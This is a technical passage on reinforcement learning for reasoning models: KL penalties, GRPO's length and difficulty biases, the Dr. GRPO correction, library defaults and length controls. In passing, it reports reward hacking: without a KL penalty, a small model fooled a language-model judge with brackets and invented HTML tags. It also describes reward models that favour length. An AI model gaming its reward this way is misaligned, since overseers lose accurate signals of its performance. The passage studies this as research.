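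In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If each period of training reached its optimum, the policy would gain a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$ per period, and after $i$ periods it would be proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(o)\exp(iR(o)/\beta)$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. For R1-Zero, the coefficient would be about 0.00004 after 26 references, and correct answers would still keep their original odds relative to one another.

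Real training does not reach the optimum in the 400 steps between resets, and whatever drift has occurred by then becomes part of the new reference. In the earlier example, the model writes in English 90% of the time. If the odds of English to mixed language fall by 10% in each period, it writes in English only 37% of the time after 26 periods. Its divergence from a fixed reference would then be 0.84 nats, but its divergence from the moving reference would never exceed about 0.0014 nats, because that reference is at most one period old.

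So a moving reference limits how fast the model can change, but not how far it can go. There is some evidence that limiting the speed of change helps. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model to score the summaries and a stronger one to estimate their true quality. Replacing the reference every 200 steps gave better summaries than any fixed β they tried. It also beat a schedule that lowered β to β/$i$, which should have had the same optimum. They think this is partly because the penalty kept the policy near the good region it had found in the previous period. However, they were measuring the quality of short summaries, and their coefficients were hundreds of times larger than DeepSeek's.

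DeepSeek used the same KL coefficient and 400-step schedule for R1-Zero and for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. A stronger penalty therefore cannot explain why R1's reasoning was easier to read.

### The case for dropping the penalty

Many developers have gone further than DeepSeek and removed the KL penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues explain why, and they set β = 0 in all their experiments with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the GRPO loss. A reward model trained on people's preferences becomes unreliable when the policy's outputs no longer resemble the reward model's training text, and the penalty keeps the policy from moving that far. A rule that checks a final answer works equally well on any text, so the original reason for the penalty disappears. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a second copy of the model, and may improve performance.

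Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with either a rule or a language model judging correctness, and compared using no KL penalty with using a coefficient of 0.05.

| What judged the answer | Model size | Accuracy with no penalty | Accuracy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
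| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a rule scored the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With a language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed unless there was a penalty. Without one, the smaller model filled its output with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the coefficient for these runs, so a smaller one might have lowered accuracy less, but the results fit Liu and colleagues' argument.

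The weakness of the argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it concerns only the reward's accuracy, not the readability of the reasoning. Someone who cares only about answers has little reason to keep a reference policy. But the penalty was the only term that acted on readability, so anyone who wants to read the reasoning needs a replacement for it.

The other common reason for keeping the penalty is to stabilise training. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi kept it for this reason, while those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training that gradually moves a model's reasoning into another language, with a KL penalty and a reset of the reference model late in the process. Performance fell substantially when both were removed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the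 penalty's effect.

### What happens to form when only β changes

Comparisons like these usually measure accuracy and often do not measure form. Ackermann and colleagues report accuracy on GSM8K but do not compare length, language or readability. They also capped responses at 768 tokens, which would have left little room for the length growth seen in R1-Zero.

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did measure length in *MT-R1-Zero*. They applied R1-Zero's approach to translation between English and Chinese, using GRPO and a base model with 7 billion parameters. The reward combined a format check with a score from a neural network that rates translations. To test the KL penalty, they compared β = 0.01 with β = 0, running the experiment three times. Without the penalty, responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and trended upwards. The penalty restrained this growth. Translation quality improved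 similarly with and without the penalty, and most of the gain came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much.

This is fairly direct evidence that a KL penalty can hold length down. It also complicates DeepSeek's account, because GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where it does not accumulate with extra tokens. A likely explanation is that to write longer responses, a model has to lower the probability of stopping where the reference policy would have stopped, and the penalty discourages that change wherever it is applied.

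It is less clear how far the result applies to R1-Zero. Feng and colleagues used a KL coefficient ten times DeepSeek's and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Translation also needs far less reasoning than competition mathematics. The extra length in their experiment improved quality little, so limiting it did almost no harm. On harder problems, some of the extra length that a penalty prevents may be reasoning that the model needs.

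In the same work's runs without a penalty, the model began by reasoning in English and had moved to the target language by step 1,600, even for language pairs that were not in its training data. Feng and colleagues did not report the language of reasoning in the runs with a penalty, so it is unclear whether the missing penalty caused the change. They did not measure readability in either set of runs.

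Even a strong penalty would only have kept R1-Zero close to its base model, preserving that model's bad habits as well as its good ones. DeepSeek-V3-Base already switched languages on about a third of Chinese mathematics questions in Li and colleagues' tests. The first stage of R1 started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on readable examples, so the same weak penalty pulled it towards clearer writing. This presumably lasted only for the first 400 steps, until DeepSeek replaced the reference model.

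## The length bias in GRPO and its correction in Dr. GRPO

The GRPO loss depends on response length, even though a verifiable reward does not. GRPO divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in it, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes this division and the division by the group's standard deviation.

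### The two objectives

For each question, GRPO samples $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Without a KL penalty, it maximises

$$J_{\rm GRPO} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\sum_t \frac{f(\rho_{i,t},\,A_i)}{G\,|o_i|}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

The sums run over the responses in the group and the tokens in each response. $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current policy gives to token $t$, divided by the probability the token had when the model generated the response. The function $f(\rho, A)$ is the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\rho' A$, where $\rho'$ is the ratio clipped to within $\epsilon$ of 1. With a KL penalty, each token's term becomes $f$ minus β times the estimated divergence at that token.

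Dr. GRPO maximises

$$J_{\rm Dr.\,GRPO} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\sum_t \frac{f(\rho_{i,t},\,\tilde A_i)}{G}\right], \qquad \tilde A_i = R_i-\bar R$$

In the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Both objectives then raise or lower each token's log-probability in proportion to a weight, which is $A_i/(G|o_i|)$ in GRPO and $\tilde A_i/G$ in Dr. GRPO.

### What the policy gradient requires

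Training is supposed to increase the expected reward, which for one question is $\sum_o \pi(o)R(o)$. Only $\pi(o)$ changes when the network's parameters change. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_o \pi(o)\,R(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[R(o)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla\log\pi(o_t \mid o_{<t})\right]$$

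The full reward multiplies each token's term, and the sum is not divided by the response's length. The basic example in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* implements this by adding up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and multiplying the total by the advantage.

Dividing by $|o|$ gives the gradient of a different objective, in which each response's advantage is divided by its length. A correct response of 100 tokens is then rewarded four times as much as one of 400 tokens, and a wrong response is penalized less the longer it is.

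*RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes more of the length growth to giving every token in a response the same advantage, and describes the growth as a side effect of combining this uniform credit with the division by length. The derivation supports only the division by length as a cause. When the reward arrives at the end, every token comes before it, so every token should get the full reward. Estimating how promising the response looked at each point would make the updates less noisy but would not change their average direction.

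Both algorithms also subtract the group mean, and this is harmless. Subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward changes the gradient by

$$-b\sum_o \pi(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o) = -b\,\nabla\sum_o\pi(o) = -b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The group mean isn't quite a constant, since it includes the response's own reward, but a little algebra deals with that:

$$R_i-\bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

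The bracket is the response's reward minus the average reward of the others in its group, which the response cannot influence. This average is the leave-one-out baseline from an older method called RLOO. The advantage in Dr. GRPO is therefore the leave-one-out advantage times a fixed factor, which is 3/4 for groups of four and 15/16 for groups of sixteen. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this factor. ByteDance's training library verl uses the same identity in reverse to compute RLOO advantages, multiplying the group-mean version by $G/(G-1)$.

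*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) seems to contradict this. It finds that group-relative advantages are wrong by an amount that depends on the question's difficulty, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix them. The disagreement depends on which groups are counted. Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time and each group has four responses. A wrong answer's true advantage is −0.1. About 27% of wrong answers share a group with at least one right answer, and these get −0.28 on average, which is far too negative. The other 73% are in groups where every answer is wrong, and they get zero. The average over all wrong answers is therefore −0.075, exactly three quarters of the true value. So the advantages are biased within groups that contain both right and wrong answers, but the gradient over all groups still points in the right direction.

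### One group under three rules

Suppose a group contains two right answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are ±1 in GRPO and ±0.5 in Dr. GRPO.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO from 2025, has a third rule. It keeps the division by the standard deviation but uses one divisor for all the tokens in the group, which is their total number, here 1,600. Dr. GRPO needs no divisor in theory, but implementations usually divide by a constant to keep the numbers small. With a constant of 1,000, the weight on each token is:

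| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.000625 | +0.000125 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.000625 | +0.000625 | +0.000125 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.000625 | −0.000125 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.000625 | −0.000125 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the overall size of its numbers, because the learning rate can compensate for overall size. Under GRPO, a token in the short right answer gets four times the reinforcement of a token in the long right answer. A token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short wrong answer.

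The effect on length is clearest once a response's outcome is settled. Suppose the model has made a mistake it will not recover from, and is equally likely to stop and answer at 100 tokens or to write "wait" and continue to 1,000. Both paths end in a wrong answer, and making one more likely makes the other less likely. Under GRPO, stopping has a weight of −0.0025 and "wait" has −0.00025, so the update penalizes stopping more and makes "wait" more likely. Under Dr. GRPO, both have the same weight and the effects cancel on average. When the model has already found the right answer, GRPO instead encourages it to stop.

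The bias is weaker early in a response, while the outcome is still open. If two ways of starting a solution are equally likely to succeed, the positive and negative advantages that follow each of them average out to zero. Dividing by length doesn't change this as long as the right and wrong answers are about equally long. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each GRPO update, so the length bias has little effect on training. That may be true of the total, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the decision to stop or continue late in a response. The paper also predicts that responses will get shorter when most answers are right and longer when most are wrong, which fits the example.

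In the table, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor, but their penalties per token respond differently when response lengths change. If the long wrong answer had 500 tokens instead of 1,000, its penalty per token would double under GRPO and stay the same under Dr. GRPO. Under DAPO, it would rise by about 45%, because the group's total would fall from 1,600 tokens to 1,100. DAPO therefore still has the length bias, but in a weaker form. If the software counts tokens over a batch of hundreds of responses instead of one group, a single response hardly affects the total, so very little of the bias remains.

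*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) criticises GRPO for giving every response the same total weight regardless of length, and criticises rules with a shared divisor for making the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. In the example, the wrong answers contain 1,100 tokens and the right ones 500, so DAPO's weights add up to −0.6875 for the wrong answers and +0.3125 for the right ones. Dr. GRPO's weights are unbalanced in the same proportion. But this imbalance is part of the true policy gradient, which adds up the terms for all tokens, so it is not a bias in the sense used in the derivation. It could still cause problems in practice, since a few very long wrong answers can dominate an update.

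### Extra weight for very easy and very hard questions

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts, because it multiplies all the advantages in a group by $1/\sigma$. In a group of four with two right answers, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the factor is 2. With one or three right answers, $\sigma$ is about 0.43 and the factor is 2.3. The factor can vary more in larger groups. With sixteen responses, as in R1-Zero's training, it is 2 for eight right answers and 4.1 for one or fifteen. Liu and colleagues call this uneven weighting the question-level difficulty bias.

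For very large groups, the factor depends only on $p$, the model's probability of answering the question correctly:

| Probability of a right answer | Factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$. The GRPO result follows because $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% on one question therefore increases GRPO's objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another, whereas both changes increase Dr. GRPO's objective equally.

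Questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong still don't dominate training under GRPO. A model that is right 1% of the time produces few right answers to learn from, so the gradient is small even before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one parameter controls the log-odds of a right answer, and $p$ is the probability of a right answer, the gradient is $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO. Both are largest at $p = 50\%$. At 1%, Dr. GRPO's gradient is about 4% of its maximum and GRPO's is about 20%.

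The case against this division is weaker than the case against dividing by length. The division departs from the policy gradient of the success rate, but a developer might reasonably want to give more weight to questions the model hardly ever solves. It also gives more weight to questions the model almost always solves, which is harder to defend. The division doesn't directly favour one way of writing over another, so it matters less for form.

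Removing the division by the standard deviation also has drawbacks. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as trading lower bias for higher gradient variance. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation warns that, without the division, the size of each update depends on the scale of the reward and the mix of questions in the batch. If training includes a KL penalty and half the answers are right, removing the division halves the advantages but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect on their balance as doubling β.

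### The same fault in PPO code

In code, the correction for length changes one divisor. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the software pads them to the same width and keeps a mask, with 1 for each real token and 0 for padding. A typical implementation then takes a masked mean over each response. The corrected version takes a masked sum and divides it by a constant:

```python
# Divides by the response's own length (biased)
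(loss * mask).sum(axis=-1) / mask.sum(axis=-1)

# Divides by a constant (corrected)
(loss * mask).sum(axis=-1) / MAX_TOKENS
```

`MAX_TOKENS` is usually the maximum response length. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient. The full Dr. GRPO algorithm also computes advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

PPO's formula sums over tokens, so it has no length bias. But Liu and colleagues report that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by response length. Three were general training libraries (trl, OpenRLHF and verl), and two were attempts to reproduce R1-Zero (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero).

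The mismatch predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers carried the averaging over from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-length blocks. Averaging over such a block divides by a constant, which keeps the numbers stable and introduces no bias. When responses vary in length, the same code introduces a length bias.

SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two early reproductions of R1-Zero, both used PPO, and their responses also grew longer during training. PPO's formula has no length bias, but if Liu and colleagues are right about the code, the loss used in these runs had one, so the runs can't show that responses grow without a length bias in the loss.

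### Experiments with Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba. They trained it on questions from the MATH training set, using the same prompt template as R1-Zero. The reward was 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used no format reward and no KL penalty. During training, they tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

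Responses got longer as the reward rose under both algorithms, so correcting the loss did not stop length growth. When improvement in the reward slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while the length of Dr. GRPO's responses no longer grew faster than the reward. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance.

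This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because both runs used the same base model, questions and reward. It also matches the prediction that the bias should mainly lengthen wrong answers. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The division by length is the likelier cause in theory, but a run that removed only that division would test this more directly. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO was not necessarily all useful reasoning either, since the loss is only one possible cause of extra length.

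Nohara and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they trained it with GRPO's averaging over each response, or with another method, DRPO, its incorrect responses became much longer than its correct ones. As with R1-Zero, harder questions probably account for some of this gap.

A second comparison used Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which is much weaker at mathematics than Qwen2.5. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, a pattern that many researchers had interpreted in other models as a sign that long reasoning was emerging. Length grew considerably less under Dr. GRPO, which suggests that much of the growth came from GRPO's loss. The comparison does not establish how much of R1-Zero's growth had the same cause.

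Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO in a larger run, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions (levels 3 to 5) with Qwen's own prompt template. The run took 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.7% for the base model with the same template. In March 2025 this was a record for reinforcement learning on a base model of that size.

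| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, same template | 16.7% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no template | 20.0% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 26.7% | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 16.7% | 83.8% | 48.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 43.3% | 80.0% | 51.4% |

The scores show that Dr. GRPO can train a strong model, but not that it trains a more accurate one than GRPO. The other models in the table used different training recipes, and Liu and colleagues give no result for their own recipe with ordinary GRPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. (Liu and colleagues print 0.2 for the base model without a template, but their average of 38.2% requires 20.0%, or six problems.) Comparing the trained model with the base model under its prompt template also overstates the gain from training, because removing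 the template alone raises the base model's average from 26.5% to 38.2%, nearly half of the apparent improvement.

### What libraries do now

Several libraries no longer divide by response length by default, but most have not adopted Dr. GRPO in full. In trl's GRPO trainer, Hugging Face defaults to DAPO's rule, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and still divides by the group's standard deviation. The original GRPO loss remains an option, but Hugging Face advises against it in the documentation because of the length bias. Hugging Face had already dropped the division by response length by version 0.22.1, citing Liu and colleagues.

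By default, verl similarly takes one average over all tokens and divides by the group's standard deviation. According to inclusionAI's *grpo series*, its AReaL library has also removed length normalisation from its default GRPO configuration. AReaL divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids the difficulty bias because every question in the batch gets the same factor.

| Library | Default divisor for the loss | Default scaling of advantages | Settings for Dr. GRPO |
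|---|---|---|---|
| trl | Tokens in the batch | Group standard deviation | `loss_type="dr_grpo"`, `scale_rewards=False` |
| verl | Tokens in the batch | Group standard deviation | `loss_agg_mode="seq-mean-token-sum-norm"`, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |
| AReaL | No division by response length | Batch standard deviation | Group mean, no standard deviation |

The libraries differ more on the KL penalty. In trl, its coefficient β is 0 by default. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to turn the penalty on, with a default coefficient of 0.001, the same as R1-Zero's. Two developers who report using "GRPO" with default settings may therefore have trained with different losses, neither of which is the original.

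Some settings can also bring the length bias back. The `bnpo` option in trl averages the loss over the tokens in each device's local batch. If each device processes one response at a time, this is identical to the original GRPO loss. In verl, the Dr. GRPO option divides by the padded width of the batch unless the user supplies a constant. If the software pads only to the longest response in each batch, that width changes from step to step, and batches with long responses get smaller updates. The documentation recommends setting a constant.

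## Other causes of length growth and the controls for them

Correcting the loss slows length growth but does not stop it, as Liu and colleagues' runs with Dr. GRPO showed. Hard questions, the token limit, PPO's advantage estimation and reward models that score long answers higher can also make responses longer. Each cause needs a different control, so it helps to know first how much of the growth comes from the loss.

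### How much the loss explains

It is uncertain whether R1-Zero's loss divided by response length. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not. It uses the probability ratio of a whole response, whose gradient is a plain sum over tokens, so a program that followed the formula exactly would have no response-level length bias. Nohara and colleagues describe the original GRPO loss, from DeepSeek's earlier *DeepSeekMath* paper (2024), as dividing by length, and Samineni and colleagues print it that way. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, print GRPO without the division. Published formulas are evidently a poor guide to what the code did. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low clipping threshold cuts off the gradient for many tokens, which is a small hint that clipping was done token by token, as in the older formula, but only the training code could settle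 the question.

Experiments on other models give better evidence. Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew only slightly. When they trained only on right answers, right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. They attribute the growth to the loss, which divides by answer length, but they did not test a run that kept the wrong answers and removed this division. The model trained only on right answers also solved fewer puzzles (54% versus 71%), so its wrong answers probably included easier puzzles, which take less text.

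Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, removed the length bias, although they were studying accuracy. They trained a small model distilled from R1 on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, then tested it with responses capped at 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024, the cap lowered the score of the model trained on wrong answers by 5.3 points and that of the model trained on right answers by 3.8. With the length bias removed, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. If a larger drop under the cap indicates longer responses, learning from wrong answers produced longer responses even without the bias. This evidence is indirect, since they do not report response lengths, and the differences are small.

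*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the bias matters little in GRPO and much more in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant from 2025. GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(o_i)}{\pi_{\rm old}(o_i)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent in GSPO puts the division by length back into the gradient. In the first update after sampling, GSPO gives each token the same weight as GRPO does, so any difference between them must come from later updates on the same batch, when clipping takes effect.

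GSPO clips whole responses. With the paper's settings, a wrong answer drops out of the update once its ratio is more than 0.002 below 1, and a right answer drops out once its ratio is more than 0.0025 above 1. More wrong answers than right ones are therefore dropped, so the update comes mostly from right answers. Dividing by length gives the shortest right answers the most weight per token, which makes responses shorter. In a comparison where only the loss differed, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses under GRPO and progressively shorter ones under GSPO.

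The paper's correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the bias made responses longer here, while Dr. GRPO made them shorter. Both results make sense because the bias favours both short correct answers and long wrong ones, and its effect on average length depends on which effect is stronger. A corrected loss may therefore not save tokens.

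The paper's argument about GRPO relies on the balance between right and wrong answers, which the paper does not measure. Its length curves show only averages, so wrong answers could have become longer while right ones became shorter. The most defensible conclusion is that the division by length causes some of the growth in GRPO, mainly in wrong answers, and that the share it causes varies between runs.

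### Hard questions and low accuracy

With the same loss, responses can get longer or shorter depending on the training questions. When *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* trained the vision-language model with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of science questions that often involve charts and diagrams, responses became much shorter. When the training data also included DAPO-MATH-17K, whose problems need more complex reasoning, responses became longer.

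Length probably grows because longer solutions to hard problems are more often right, so training on correctness makes them more common. Most of this growth is useful. A strict length limit would remove some of the reasoning along with the padding, so any control should allow more tokens for harder questions.

Low accuracy can also make responses longer, because the length bias lengthens wrong answers. The average response should therefore grow while most answers are wrong and shrink once most are right. The effect doesn't depend on wrong answers outweighing right ones. If one response in sixteen is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and gives each of the others −0.26, so the fifteen wrong answers together weigh as much as the right one.

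R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer as its accuracy rose, so low accuracy is probably not the main cause of the later growth. When low accuracy does cause growth, correcting the loss removes the pressure to lengthen wrong answers. The model also learns more from questions it sometimes gets right than from ones it almost never solves.

### The token limit

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer earns no reward for correctness, so the limit works as a hidden length penalty. Raising the limit removes that penalty for responses with lengths between the old and new limits. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jumps in R1-Zero's length and accuracy at step 8,200 to the higher limit.

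Part of the jump in length may have required no learning. Suppose 5% of responses were hitting the old limit of 32,768 tokens and would have averaged 50,000 without it. Doubling the limit would immediately add about 860 tokens to the overall average, without any change to the model. Growth over the following steps would be better evidence that the model had learned to write more.

Some developers raise the limit in stages. Mu and colleagues report that the developers of DeepScaleR, a small model, raised it from 8,192 to 16,384 and then 24,576 tokens. They had noticed that most responses that ran over the limit were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly, so a low limit early in training saved computation. Length curves from such a run may rise at each stage for the same reason as R1-Zero's.

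A low limit can also be used deliberately to control length, but it tends to remove useful reasoning. When Mu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR further with limits of 8,192 and 4,096 tokens, its average response on four mathematics benchmarks shrank by only 5.6% and 7.6%. Li and colleagues found much larger reductions after 800 steps with limits of about 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Responses on AIME 2024 averaged 6,684 and 3,419 tokens, compared with 12,885 under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was also lower, at 34.8% and 32.5%, compared with 41.0%.

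The difference probably comes from how Mu and colleagues chose which models to report. They took the checkpoint with the shortest outputs among those that had lost no more than one point of validation accuracy, so their figures show roughly how much a limit can shorten outputs with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepScaleR had also already trained under an 8,192-token limit, which left less length to remove.

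A hard limit also gives a correct solution that would have finished one token after the limit the same score as a wrong one. DAPO smooths this boundary with overlong reward shaping. In the form Li and colleagues give, the penalty is zero until a response enters a buffer before the maximum length, then grows linearly to 1 at the maximum. With a maximum of 16,384 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, the penalty starts at 12,288 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 14,336.

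This penalty controls runaway responses, but not growth from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (LUSPO) used a weaker version, with a maximum penalty of 0.3 over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 32,768. The penalty therefore started at 28,672 tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 11,014 tokens under LUSPO, so the penalty would have affected only the longest ones.

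### PPO's advantage estimates

PPO can favour long wrong answers even when its loss does not divide by length. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Each token's advantage depends on how much the prediction changes after that token, and a parameter λ reduces the influence of changes further ahead.

Suppose the value model always predicts 0.5. The prediction then turns out wrong only at the end, and a token $k$ places before the end gets the advantage

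$$A = \lambda^k (R - 0.5)$$

Suppose the model has already made a fatal mistake, so the reward will be 0, but the value model still predicts 0.5. If the model stops, its last token gets an advantage of −0.5. If it writes "wait" and continues for 900 tokens, the advantage of "wait" is almost zero when λ is 0.95. Training therefore makes stopping less likely. With λ = 1, both choices get −0.5, so training favours neither. The problem would also disappear if the value model predicted 0 after the mistake.

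*DeepSeek-R1* points out that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response when the reasoning is long, because later text may revise or contradict what the model wrote earlier. In DeepSeek's tests on MATH, PPO was considerably less accurate than GRPO with λ set to 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but nearly as accurate with λ set to 1.0.

Samineni and colleagues cite *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi et al., 2025) for a theoretical argument that the optimisation itself produces longer responses. They also mention VAPO, which pretrains the value model and adjusts the advantage estimate to response length. Setting λ to 1 is the simplest control, but it makes the updates noisier.

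### Reward models that favour long answers

A verifiable reward gives a correct answer the same score at any length, but a reward model trained on human preferences may score longer answers higher. People often prefer longer answers, so the model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write longer answers.

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, against a reward model that scored answers to chat prompts. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, its average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The problem is clearer in the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose responses on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

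The most direct control is to correct the reward model's length bias, for example by training it on preferred and rejected answers of similar length, as DeepSeek did for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so a bias toward length would have affected the chain of thought less directly. DeepSeek also limited the effect of any such bias by using preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage. None of this applies to R1-Zero, which had no learned reward model.

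### Length penalties and budgets

A developer can also put length into the reward. This works whatever caused the growth, which makes it convenient, but it can remove useful reasoning if the penalty is badly designed. Li and colleagues and Nohara and colleagues give the formulas for several methods:

| Method | How length changes the reward | Treatment of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Subtracts a penalty near the maximum length | Same penalty |
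| Kimi k1.5 | Adds 0.5 for the shortest response in the group, falling to −0.5 for the longest | No bonus, but the same penalty |
| L1 | Subtracts a penalty for missing a target length in either direction | Same penalty |
| ALP | Subtracts a penalty proportional to length and to accuracy on the question | Same penalty |
| Group relative reward rescaling | Multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length | No effect if the reward is 0 |

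When a length penalty is added to the reward in GRPO, even a tiny penalty can have a large effect on easy questions, where all the responses are correct. Suppose a question has four correct responses, and one loses 0.01 for being longer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the three shorter responses an advantage of +0.58 and the longer one −1.73, exactly as if the longer one had been the only wrong answer. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the difference in advantage would stay at 0.01.

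Applying the penalty only to right answers does not prevent this. Li and colleagues tested one such penalty, from Arora and Zanette, at strengths of 0.01 and 0.2. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 41% at both strengths, the same as under GRPO. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy was 87.2% under GRPO but 76.0% with the penalty at 0.01 and 60.5% at 0.2. If the test used GRPO's normalised advantages, the arithmetic predicts a large loss even at 0.01.

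Li and colleagues propose group relative reward rescaling to avoid rewarding brevity for its own sake. It multiplies the reward $R$ by a factor that depends on the response's length $\ell$ and the average length $\bar\ell$ in its group:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

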